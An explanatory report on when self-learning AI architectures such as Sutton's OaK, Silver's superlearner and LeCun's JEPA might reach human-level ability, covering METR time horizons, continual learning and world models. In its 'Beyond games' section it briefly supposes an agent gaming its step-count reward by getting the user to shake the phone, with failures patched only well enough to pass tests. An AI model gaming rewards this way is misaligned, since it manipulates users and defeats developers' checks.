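# How Soon a Self-Learning AI Architecture Could Reach Human-Level Ability

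## What is being forecast, and why the architecture matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, in good part because they disagree about what sort of system it will be. Many forecasts assume AGI will be a large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, which first learns to predict human-written text. A minority of researchers instead expect AGI to come from a self-learning architecture, a general design for an AI system that acquires most of its knowledge and skills from its own experience, with little built in beforehand. Their forecasts, known as timelines, range from a few years to a few decades.

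The architecture matters for the date because it determines which evidence is relevant. If LLMs can reach AGI, years of measurements of LLMs help forecasters estimate how much progress remains. If AGI needs a different learning method, those measurements are of the wrong kind of system, and forecasters have to guess how long people will take to find a method that nobody has yet seen work at that level.

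### How LLMs learn, and how a self-learning system would

An LLM is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, it predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and software adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more likely. This process repeats over trillions of words. This is imitation learning, which means learning to reproduce recorded human behaviour. A chess program trained this way on grandmasters' games would learn to play the moves a grandmaster would play, without using the results of the games.

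In the next stage, the model is trained on feedback. People rate its answers, and developers adjust the weights towards the answers that people preferred. Since 2024 developers have also trained models heavily on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, and if the answer is right, the training makes that kind of reasoning more likely. Both methods are forms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by this method alone, starting with random moves, playing against itself and reinforcing the moves that led to wins. In *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on AI that would learn as brains do, Byrnes (2025) considers AlphaZero a better analogy for such a system than any LLM.

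An LLM's weights normally stay fixed after training. If a user explains an office's filing system to the model, it can use the explanation as long as that text remains part of its input, but its weights don't change. With continual learning, the model would keep learning during use, adding new knowledge while keeping the old. A new employee learns this way, finding out within a few weeks where the files are while keeping the skills she already had.

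Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, considers an LLM's fixed weights a basic fault. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he objects that an LLM does not change when something unexpected happens. Patel answers that models do change course within a single problem, dropping an approach that has failed and starting again. Both descriptions are accurate, because a model can correct itself during a conversation but does not retain the correction afterward.

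Sutton's alternative is a system that operates in a continuous stream of sensation, action and reward. Its knowledge consists of predictions about that stream, so it can test them against what happens next, and it needs no separate training phase. Part of that knowledge is a world model, which predicts what will happen, including the results of the system's own actions, such as a cup falling when the system pushes it off a table. Sutton denies that LLMs have a world model, since they learn to predict what a person would say, but Patel thinks they clearly have one.

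The two kinds of system overlap. An LLM that practises on mathematics problems is learning from its own attempts, and even AlphaZero's makers gave it the rules of its games. A paradigm is a family of AI systems that share a basic learning method, and it is not obvious whether adding continual learning to an LLM would create a new paradigm or a better LLM.

Compute is the amount of calculation used in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. A run of 3×10²³ FLOP would take about nine and a half years on one chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about three and a half days on a thousand such chips. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that such a run would cost roughly $200,000 and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 five years later.

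Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of data or experience. Byrnes points out that a person operating an unfamiliar robot improves rapidly within a few hours. A machine that needed ten thousand hours of practice to learn the same skill would be far less sample-efficient, even if fast chips let it simulate those hours in about an hour. Cheap compute can therefore hide poor sample efficiency, but only where someone can supply the data or the simulation.

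### Two meanings of "human-level"

Bergmann and Downie's overview for IBM, *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (2024), lists human-level performance on cognitive tasks and the ability to learn new tasks as separate definitions of AGI. A system could meet the first definition long before the second, though the two are easy to confuse.

Byrnes, replying to readers, expects that LLM developers who wanted an AI to run a restaurant would collect emails and files from people who have run one and train the model on them, or perhaps build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. A human owner instead learns by opening the restaurant, making mistakes and improving. Human-level ability can mean performing a known task as well as a person or learning a new task as fast as one. Both the AI and the owner might run a restaurant well, but only the owner has shown the second kind of ability.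 Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean this second kind, the capacity to work out things one does not yet know.

Another participant in that discussion saw no important difference. They argued that if AIs can gather the data and build the practice environments themselves, the process ends with an AI that has the skill, and one may as well call that learning. Byrnes replied that such projects are often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data do not exist. The two seem to disagree more about how practical such projects are than about definitions. The participant's objection is strong for programming, where practice problems are plentiful and software can mark them, but weaker for a job that few people have done and nobody has recorded.

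This ambiguity makes timelines hard to compare. One forecaster may give 2029 for the first meaning and another 2045 for the second without disagreeing.

### Where LLMs stand in late 2026

LLMs have become far better at performing tasks. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's LLM. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. AI had already solved hundreds of other long-open problems since September.

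In software, the usual yardstick is the time horizon, introduced by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an AI agent has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group times people on each task, then estimates the horizon by fitting a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By May the best measured model had reached around 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks were too easy to give reliable figures beyond that.

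These tasks are self-contained, mostly software work, and have a clear test of success. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project could do in two hours. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. Among tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a 50% bar does not account for reliability, which he considers the chief weakness of these systems.

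METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), partly addressed such complaints. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. One required models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

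The mathematical results have already weakened one argument for a new paradigm. In 2025 Byrnes wrote that LLMs gain their powers quickly by imitating human text, but that this approach has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, and he saw no clear way to make them much better beyond it. A reader objected that reinforcement learning on top of a strong LLM could well let it solve problems people can't, wherever a machine can check the answer. The reader was right about mathematics, but the ceiling argument still applies to work without such a check. Understanding AI acknowledges that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and code.

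The dispute over LLMs has moved towards learning. Few people can now argue against LLMs by naming a hard, well-defined problem that they will never solve. Sceptics instead ask whether an LLM could enter an unfamiliar job, without a data set or automatic marking, and improve as fast as a person does. Patel summarises Sutton as saying that LLMs cannot learn on the job, and that no amount of scale will remove the need for an architecture that can.

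### Two ways to reach a date

One way to forecast is to extend the trend of a measured quantity, such as training compute or a benchmark score. For example, according to Lee's figures, GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do twelve-hour tasks in February 2026. Task length grew 180-fold in those 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would reach a working year (2,000 hours) around the end of 2028.

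This forecast is less precise than it looks, because METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The same arithmetic gives early 2030 with the low figure and mid-2027 with the high one, and that range reflects the uncertainty in only one data point. The benchmark may also overstate what the models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI manages much shorter tasks in the companies' real work. He also argues that OpenAI's internal figure for task length at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The chart also doesn't show where human-level ability begins, least of all human-level ability to learn.

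The other way starts from the architecture. The forecaster decides which ideas are missing, estimates how long people will take to find them, and then adds the time to build and train a system that uses them, drawing on different evidence for each step.

The most direct evidence about what is missing comes from controlled tests of how much data machines and people need to learn the same thing. The brain is also useful evidence, because it is the one working example of a general learner. So is a small prototype of the proposed idea, if it can do something that LLMs cannot.

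The time needed to find the ideas is much harder to estimate. One way to estimate it is from the timing of earlier discoveries. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* does this with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the best guide to how long something will last is how long it has already lasted. If *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer, the network design beneath LLMs, is nine years old, so the median wait for an advance of that size is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which is sixteen years old, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five.

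The essay emphasizes the early end of these ranges, but the same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized idea will take more than 27 years. The estimates also depend on the choice of *a*. If the missing piece were as basic as the neural network, which dates from the 1950s, the median wait would be around seventy years. The essay calls this unlikely because the brain is also a neural network.

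AI may also shorten the search. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports on an investigation in which METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. METR's best estimate is that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (the range is 1.3 to 3), and that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. These estimates concern improvements to LLMs on tasks that are easy to measure. They don't show whether the same assistance would find a new principle of learning, and Byrnes expects LLMs to be no more than a useful research tool in that search.

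The evidence on building and training includes research roadmaps, which show how many steps their authors think remain, and brain-based estimates of the compute needed. One such estimate, the lifetime anchor, is based on the computation a brain performs while growing up. Algorithmic progress, which allows the same result to be reached with less compute or data, also matters. As a precedent, ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that gap to scaling up, and the data centres now exist.

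Byrnes's forecast shows that the steps to AGI can take very different amounts of time. He tentatively guesses that AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away, and nearly all of that time is the wait for the idea behind a new method. He allows at most two years for the method to go from looking irrelevant to far exceeding human ability, with perhaps a couple of weeks for a training run.

The main positions differ on all three steps. Sutton expects progress from agents that learn from reward, which the OaK and superlearner designs aim to build. Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, would keep deep learning but replace LLMs with systems that learn to predict the world, such as his JEPA design. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. Byrnes expects progress from the learning algorithm of the human cortex. Patel thinks learning from experience can be added to LLMs. Astral Codex Ten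 holds that LLM trends remain the best guide even if a new paradigm proves necessary. Among Byrnes's readers, one sees no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, and another expects most gains to come from scale, whatever the design.

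## Roadmaps for agents that learn from reward: Sutton, Silver and Carmack

Richard Sutton, David Silver and John Carmack are each trying to build an AI that learns by acting and collecting reward. Sutton runs Oak Lab in Toronto. Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. Carmack, who programmed the video game *Doom*, runs Keen Technologies in Dallas, where Sutton worked until July 2026.

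*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, hypothesises that maximising reward is enough to produce perception, knowledge, learning and the other abilities that make up intelligence. To find enough food, for example, a squirrel needs to see, climb and remember where it buried its nuts. If the hypothesis is right, engineers can build one learning system and leave it to develop the separate abilities. The hypothesis doesn't imply a date, though, because it doesn't specify which algorithm could do this or how long the learning would take. Sutton has gone furthest in filling in those details.

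### How OaK would learn

Sutton's OaK (Options and Knowledge) architecture extends a simpler four-part agent that Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) describe in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*. Perception turns the stream of observations into a state, a summary of the agent's situation. A policy chooses an action in each state, and a value function estimates how much reward will follow. A transition model, the agent's world model, predicts the next state and reward. The agent plans by imagining an action, predicting the state it would lead to and estimating that state's value. All four parts learn continually while the agent runs.

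Planning one action at a time is impractical for long tasks. Someone planning a trip to another city thinks about taking a train to the airport without planning each footstep. OaK gives the agent larger units of this kind, called options. Formally, an option is a pair (π, γ). The policy π gives the probability π(*a* | *s*) of taking action *a* in state *s*. The stopping condition γ determines whether the option continues or ends in each state. In the option "walk to the door", π steers the agent towards the door and γ ends the walk when the agent arrives.

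Designers can't write these options in advance, since they don't know what world the agent will face. The agent has to invent them. Sutton's abstract for a conference talk, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, describes a cycle of five steps:

1. The agent constructs a feature, a new quantity computed from its state.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature high.
3. By trial and error, it learns an option that solves the subtask.
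4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the option will end and how much reward the agent will collect on the way.
5. It plans with that model.

New features can build on old ones, so the cycle can in principle produce more and more abstract concepts. Sutton illustrated this in a May 2026 lecture at MIT with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he narrated the problems the baby set itself, such as getting a toy to repeat its sound.

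*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) demonstrates steps 2 to 5 in small grid worlds, including one with four rooms. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a robot starts in one room and earns 50 points for reaching an exit in the opposite room. It loses 1 point for each move and 5 more if the move is through mud. The robot has constructed a feature that equals 1 in the east doorway of its room and 0 everywhere else. Its subtask gives a bonus for stopping where the feature is 1, but the robot still loses points for moves and mud. The straight path to the doorway takes six moves, two of them through mud, and loses 16 points. A detour takes nine dry moves and loses 9, so the robot learns an option that takes the detour. If the subtask had rewarded only a quick arrival, the robot would have learned to go through the mud.

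The robot then learns a model of this option: from the starting corner, it ends in the east doorway at a cost of 9. Suppose other options lead from there to the next doorway for 7 points and on to the exit for 5. The robot can work out that this route yields 50 − 9 − 7 − 5 = 29 points and compare it with, say, 25 points for the route through the north doorway. Without options, it would have to search among sequences of 21 single moves, of which there are more than four trillion. In general, planning updates the value *v* of each state by the rule

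*v*(*s*) ← max over options *o* of [ *r*(*s*, *o*) + Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *o*) *v*(*s′*) ],

where *r*(*s*, *o*) is the reward the agent expects to collect during the option, *p*(*s′* | *s*, *o*) is the probability that the option ends in state *s′*, and the sum runs over all the states where it could end.

### A step size for every weight

All this learning has to happen in a neural network that never stops changing, so the adjustments it makes to learn something new can destroy what it knew before. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton's proposed solution starts with the size of the adjustments.

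Take the simplest case, a predictor whose output *y* is a weighted sum of its inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. When the right answer turns out to be *y\**, the standard method changes each weight by

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ + α (*y\** − *y*) *x*ᵢ.

An engineer usually picks one step size α and applies it to every weight. OaK gives each weight its own step size αᵢ, which the agent learns. If the error is 2 and the input is 1, a weight with a step size of 0.1 moves by 0.2, while a weight with a step size of 0.0001 moves by 0.0002. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton explains that most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would change only the few that need changing.

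The agent needs a way to learn the step sizes themselves. IDBD, an algorithm Sutton published in 1992, raises a weight's step size when its recent corrections keep going in the same direction, which suggests the weight is changing too slowly. It lowers the step size when the corrections keep reversing, which suggests the weight is responding to noise. Oak Lab has extended IDBD to neural networks. In the lab's tests, the new version found the real pattern in a noisy stream while the standard method learned the noise, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. This result leaves open whether the method would protect the knowledge in a very large network.

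### The missing algorithms

In the MIT lecture, Sutton said of reliable continual learning that "we don't have it yet", and gave this as the main reason he can't show large-scale examples of OaK. Besides forgetting, he named the problem of loss of plasticity, in which a network that has learned for a long time gradually becomes unable to learn anything new.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), including Sutton, measured this failure in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained an image-recognition network on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling apart a new pair of picture categories, such as two kinds of animal. They tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower its score. Accuracy still fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, roughly the level of a simple linear model.

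Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running estimate of how useful each unit in the network is and occasionally replaces a few of the least useful with randomly initialised ones. An ordinary network gets random weights only at the start, and Sutton's explanation is that training uses up this variety. With a steady supply of new units, the network kept learning new pairs well through thousands of tasks.

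Later work suggests that ordinary methods may also do much to preserve plasticity. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) combined layer normalisation, which keeps signals inside the network at a steady scale, with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. The combination preserved plasticity on a range of changing tasks. Both techniques are already common in LLMs. This supports Patel's case that developers can add learning from experience to LLMs, though a model that keeps its plasticity may still forget what it learned earlier.

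Continual learning is also the part of OaK that LLM developers could most easily borrow. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder, told Sequoia Capital that the new algorithms could work for LLMs, but developers would have to train a model with them from scratch. The algorithms learn how to learn while the model acquires knowledge, so developers can't add them to a finished model. If Oak Lab succeeds at continual learning, the first system to benefit might well be an LLM.

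Constructing features is a separate gap, because Sutton has many ideas about how an agent should build useful new features from old ones but no specific proposal. Sutton and colleagues also considered perception perhaps the least understood part of their basic agent. An agent with thousands of options must also decide which possibilities are worth imagining, a problem called search control. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* says the methods OaK would need for this are "yet to be invented". The paper's demonstration also ran its steps one after another, whereas OaK must run them all at once, with each step depending on others that are still changing. Sutton thinks much of the rest, including learning the options and their models, would follow once continual learning works.

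The Alberta Plan puts these problems in an order, with twelve steps:

| Steps | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Continual learning, first with given features and then with features the system finds |
| 3–6 | Predicting and controlling a stream of experience that never resets |
| 7 | Planning to maximise average reward |
| 8 | A first complete prototype, which plans one action at a time |
| 9 | Search control and exploration |
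| 10 | Subtasks, options, option models and planning with them |
| 11 | OaK |
| 12 | An agent that amplifies the intelligence of another, such as a person |

The plan aims to face the hardest issues early, in the simplest setting where they arise. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that step 2, continual deep learning, is almost the most important because it makes everything else possible. Four years into the plan, he hoped to achieve it "in the next couple years". Researchers can start at any step, and his group reported progress on complete prototypes in 2022, so he hasn't spent all four years on step 2. But a full OaK agent can't work without continual deep learning.

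### Sutton's date and Oak Lab's target

In the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Sutton estimated about a one-in-four chance that someone would create an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030. According to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), he expected the chance to rise dramatically each year after that because computing keeps getting cheaper.

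That reason fits awkwardly with his own research plan, because the main obstacle he names is a missing algorithm, which cheaper chips don't supply. They help indirectly, by letting researchers run more experiments and use less efficient methods. In the MIT lecture, Sutton imagined a core architecture of about five pages of code. Someone could work out those five pages next year or in thirty years, and the price of computing does little to help predict when. The Alberta Plan was meant to take five to ten years, so it would end between 2027 and 2032, but it stressed that the path has gaps and might lead elsewhere.

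Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab on 13 July 2026. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes the lab's long-term goal as an agent with "a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time" on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. The expected energy savings would come from the lab's algorithms, which learn from each moment as it comes, without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*.

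Javed acknowledges that the goal is impossible today, since holding a trillion parameters in current memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks it could become possible in five to ten years. Sutton supports this with Moore's law, the trend of cheaper and denser chips. If efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needs 2,000 watts now would need 20 then. Five years would bring only a tenfold gain, so the agent would already have to run on 200 watts today. If efficiency doubled every two years instead, the hundredfold gain would take about thirteen years.

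The calculation also assumes that the right algorithm already exists, or soon will. Javed believes such an algorithm could use less than 2,000 watts on today's hardware, but the lab hasn't shown an agent that does. The target also covers only size and power use, and a trillion-parameter agent could meet it without being as capable as a person, so "five to ten years" is not a forecast of human-level ability.

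### Silver's superlearner

Silver has much more money and is more radical about excluding human knowledge. His company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round in European history, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. It plans to build what Silver calls a superlearner, which would discover all its knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to new science. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a system with no pre-training and no imitation of people. They work for Sequoia, which co-led the funding, so they have good reason to be enthusiastic, but they give no date and call the timeline to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, "uncertain".

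AlphaZero is the main evidence that such learning can work. It combines a search program with a neural network that, for any position, suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. The search explores how the game could continue after those moves and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. AlphaZero plays against itself, and after each game, training moves the network's suggestions towards the search's choices and its estimates towards the actual result, which improves later searches.

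*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, which was given the rules of each game but no human games. In chess, it surpassed Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. Over the full nine hours of training, it played 44 million games against itself, generated on 5,000 specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

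An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, is the usual evidence that human data can hold a system back. Huang and Lin say that removing human games raised AlphaGo's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. A gap that large predicts that the weaker player will win about one game in 1,800. But DeepMind also improved the network and the learning method between those two programs. AlphaGo Master, which had the same improvements but started from human games, reached a rating of 4,858, against 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. Most of the rise therefore came from better methods. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program can master Go without human games, but these results don't show that using them held the program back much.

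AlphaZero's search used the game's exact rules to work out what each move would do. MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), learned its own model of the game instead. The model predicts the reward, the value of a position and the likely good moves, which is all that planning needs, and doesn't reproduce the board or screen. MuZero matched AlphaZero in the board games and set a record across 57 Atari video games, with a median score about 20 times that of a human tester. It used 20 billion frames of each Atari game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed. A version that reused old experience needed only a hundredth as many frames, and its median score was lower but still superhuman.

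Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the field has no instances of learning a model and then planning with it, which MuZero seems to contradict. He immediately acknowledged that someone might find a counterexample, and Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the agent discovers for itself. MuZero doesn't contradict the narrower claim, because its model advances one action at a time and has no multi-step actions like "take the train to the airport". OaK's options are meant to provide these.

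Ineffable has also hired Junhyuk Oh, who worked on having machines discover learning rules. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a population of agents whose updates came from a second network, and adjusted that network so that the agents would earn more reward. The rule it learned on 57 Atari games outperformed human-designed rules on those games, and also beat existing methods on ProcGen, a set of games it had never seen. This is among the more interesting results for timelines, because Sutton's estimate depends on someone finding better algorithms and here a machine found one. But the search still needed fast simulated games with scores, worked within a framework that people had designed, and did not produce the long-lived continual learner that OaK requires.

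Silver and Sutton agree that agents should learn from reward but differ on how much prior knowledge to allow. Javed accepts any amount of pre-training on human data, provided the system keeps learning afterwards, and Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning should work together. Silver's superlearner starts without text or examples. In the podcast, Alfred Lin pointed out that a student can absorb ten thousand years of accumulated knowledge at school far faster than anyone could rediscover it. Javed answered that an agent would encounter human culture as part of its experience. A superlearner that has to reinvent language and science can't learn from that accumulated knowledge, and nobody has shown how long the reinvention would take.

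The two also disagree about hardware. Oak Lab aims for 20 watts, while Ineffable will run on Google's data centres with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Perhaps early versions need large computers and later ones don't, but Ineffable, the best-funded developer of self-learning AI, isn't planning to build it cheaply.

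### Beyond games

An obvious objection to this evidence is that games suit reinforcement learning unusually well. They have a clear reward, and a computer can simulate them perfectly, millions of times. Neither is true of a company or a hospital. Sutton accepts part of this objection. He told Sequoia Capital that AI can do games and mathematics because "we know the model", while elsewhere the agent must learn it.

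Silver and Sutton gave their fullest reply in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025). They conceded that reinforcement learning had not moved from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world, which helps explain why LLMs overtook it. They also thought the field had given up too much when it switched to human data. In a passage quoted in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, they argue that human knowledge reduced the need for exploration and world models, and that the switch may have "thrown out the baby with the bathwater".

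They answered that reward could come from the world's many measurable signals, such as profits, exam results, energy use and heart rate. A user could state a goal in ordinary language, and the system would choose and combine the relevant signals. An agent asked to improve someone's fitness might track resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and would adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, such agents would keep adapting for months or years.

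Their example from mathematics was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. But a proof checker is as exact as the rules of chess, so AlphaProof isn't evidence against the objection about messier work.

Finding a reward signal is also easier than finding one that still tracks the intended goal when an agent optimizes hard for it. An agent rewarded for its user's daily steps could raise the count by persuading the user to shake the phone. A commenter on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* expects developers to patch such failures well enough to pass every test they try, and expects the failures to recur in more extreme situations.

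Slow feedback is a harder problem for anyone forecasting an early date. AlphaZero got the results of 44 million chess games in nine hours. A fitness agent that needs a month to see whether its advice worked gets twelve results a year from each user. A million users would supply twelve million results a year, but then the agent learns what works for people in general. Javed dislikes this compromise in existing products. The code editor Cursor already updates its autocomplete model from many users' behaviour, which he considers an inefficient kind of continual learning. He wants to teach his own copy something specific without his feedback having to outweigh that of a hundred thousand other users.

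Simulation could restore the speed. Sonya Huang, who interviewed Sutton and Javed with Lin, pointed out that several self-driving companies train mainly in simulators and then adjust to real roads. Javed replied that engineers had to build each simulator, compare it with reality and fix the differences, and he suspected that some problems worth solving would not justify such a team. Coding agents can now do much of that engineering, which weakens his argument somewhat. Sutton's deeper objection is that a simulator is always far simpler than the world, so it will miss details such as the wear in a robot's motors or what another person is thinking. He and Javed call this the big world hypothesis, and they conclude that agents should build their own simulators, learn from them and correct them as they go. Ineffable seems to be taking a different route, since Huang and Lin describe its agent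 as learning "in a world built to teach it".

Carmack has tested a small part of the gap between simulation and reality by having an agent play Atari games without an emulator. Most Atari research uses an emulator, a program that waits for the agent to choose an action before drawing the next frame. At Keen Technologies, a camera watches a real screen, motors move a real joystick, and the game continues whether or not the agent has chosen. In a May 2025 talk, Carmack reported that delays between seeing and acting, which emulator studies usually leave out, badly hurt the performance of existing learning algorithms. He also proposed a test in which one agent cycles repeatedly through several Atari games, so that forgetting an old game lowers its score.

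Existing algorithms struggled with Atari games even though playing one is about the simplest thing a robot could do and the game has a score. This suggests that results from emulators overstate how ready these methods are for the physical world. Carmack has nevertheless been more optimistic than Sutton. In 2023 he told Dallas Innovates, a business publication, that he saw a 60% chance of "initial success" in AGI by 2030, a looser standard than Sutton's AI "not unlike human beings". Keen hired Sutton that September, according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*. Sutton and Javed left less than three years later to rethink deep learning itself, which they had come to consider too weak a foundation for an agent that learns throughout its life.

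## Roadmaps for systems that learn to predict the world: LeCun and brain-inspired designs

Yann LeCun agrees with Sutton that an AI needs a world model, but he expects it to learn most of that model by watching, without rewards. Video is plentiful, and he often says that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as an LLM has from text. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to start AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) in Paris. The company builds on the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022.

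### Predicting an encoding instead of a picture

Suppose a camera films a car on a street lined with trees. A model might predict where the car will be in a second, but it can't predict how every leaf will move, because the video doesn't contain the necessary information. LLMs can handle uncertainty by giving a probability to each possible next word. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, LeCun explains that nobody knows how to do the same for all possible video frames. A model that has to predict pixels therefore uses much of its capacity on details it can't predict, such as the movement of leaves.

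JEPA instead predicts a summary of the next frame, and training determines what the summary leaves out. One round of training has four steps:

1. A neural network, the encoder *E*, turns the current frame *x*ₜ into a list of numbers, the encoding *z*ₜ.
2. A second network, the predictor *P*, takes *z*ₜ and the agent's action *a*ₜ and predicts the next encoding.
3. The encoder turns the next real frame into *z*ₜ₊₁.
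4. Software adjusts both networks to bring the prediction closer to *z*ₜ₊₁.

An encoder might record only the position of a cup on a table. The cup is at 20 cm, a robot pushes it, and the predictor predicts that it will move to 25 cm. If the next frame shows it at 24 cm, the squared error is 1 cm². The leaves outside the window don't affect the error because the encoder omits them.

The encoder can also leave out everything. If it turns every frame into the same list of zeros, the prediction error is zero, but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this failure collapse, and most of the technical work on JEPA has gone into preventing it.

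Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, prevent it by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

*L* = ‖*P*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *z*ₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(*Z*)

The first term is the prediction error. In the second, *Z* is a large batch of encodings, and SIGReg measures how far their distribution is from a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. It does this by projecting the encodings onto 1,024 random directions and checking whether each projection looks like a bell curve. If all the encodings are identical, each projection is a single spike and the penalty is large. The weight λ, set at 0.1, balances the two terms so that the encodings stay both predictable and varied.

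Another weakness is that the standard predictor gives only one answer. If the car might turn left or right at a junction, the prediction with the lowest average squared error lies halfway between the two encodings and may describe neither turn. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a version that predicts a range of futures, but that version's developers have tested it only in theory and in toy experiments.

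### How a predictor becomes a planner

To use the model, someone gives the robot a picture of the goal, and the encoder turns it into *z*_goal. The planner then looks for the sequence of actions that minimises

*C* = ‖*ẑ*_H − *z*_goal‖²,

where *ẑ*_H is the encoding that the predictor expects after *H* steps. If the goal picture shows the cup at 40 cm, and three candidate plans would leave it at 33, 38 and 46, their costs are 49, 4 and 36. The planner tries hundreds of random sequences, keeps the best few, generates new ones that resemble them and repeats. The robot carries out the first action or two, looks again and makes a new plan.

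This resembles the way MuZero plans, but MuZero's model predicts reward, which ties it to one game. JEPA trains without reward, so the same model can be used for any goal that can be shown in a picture. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. It makes a complete plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a system built on a large pre-trained image encoder, and performs about as well as that system overall on simulated tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into place. Its prediction error rises much more when an object teleports than when the object changes colour, which suggests that the model has learned something about physical continuity. But it can only plan a short way ahead, because each predicted step adds some error to the next.

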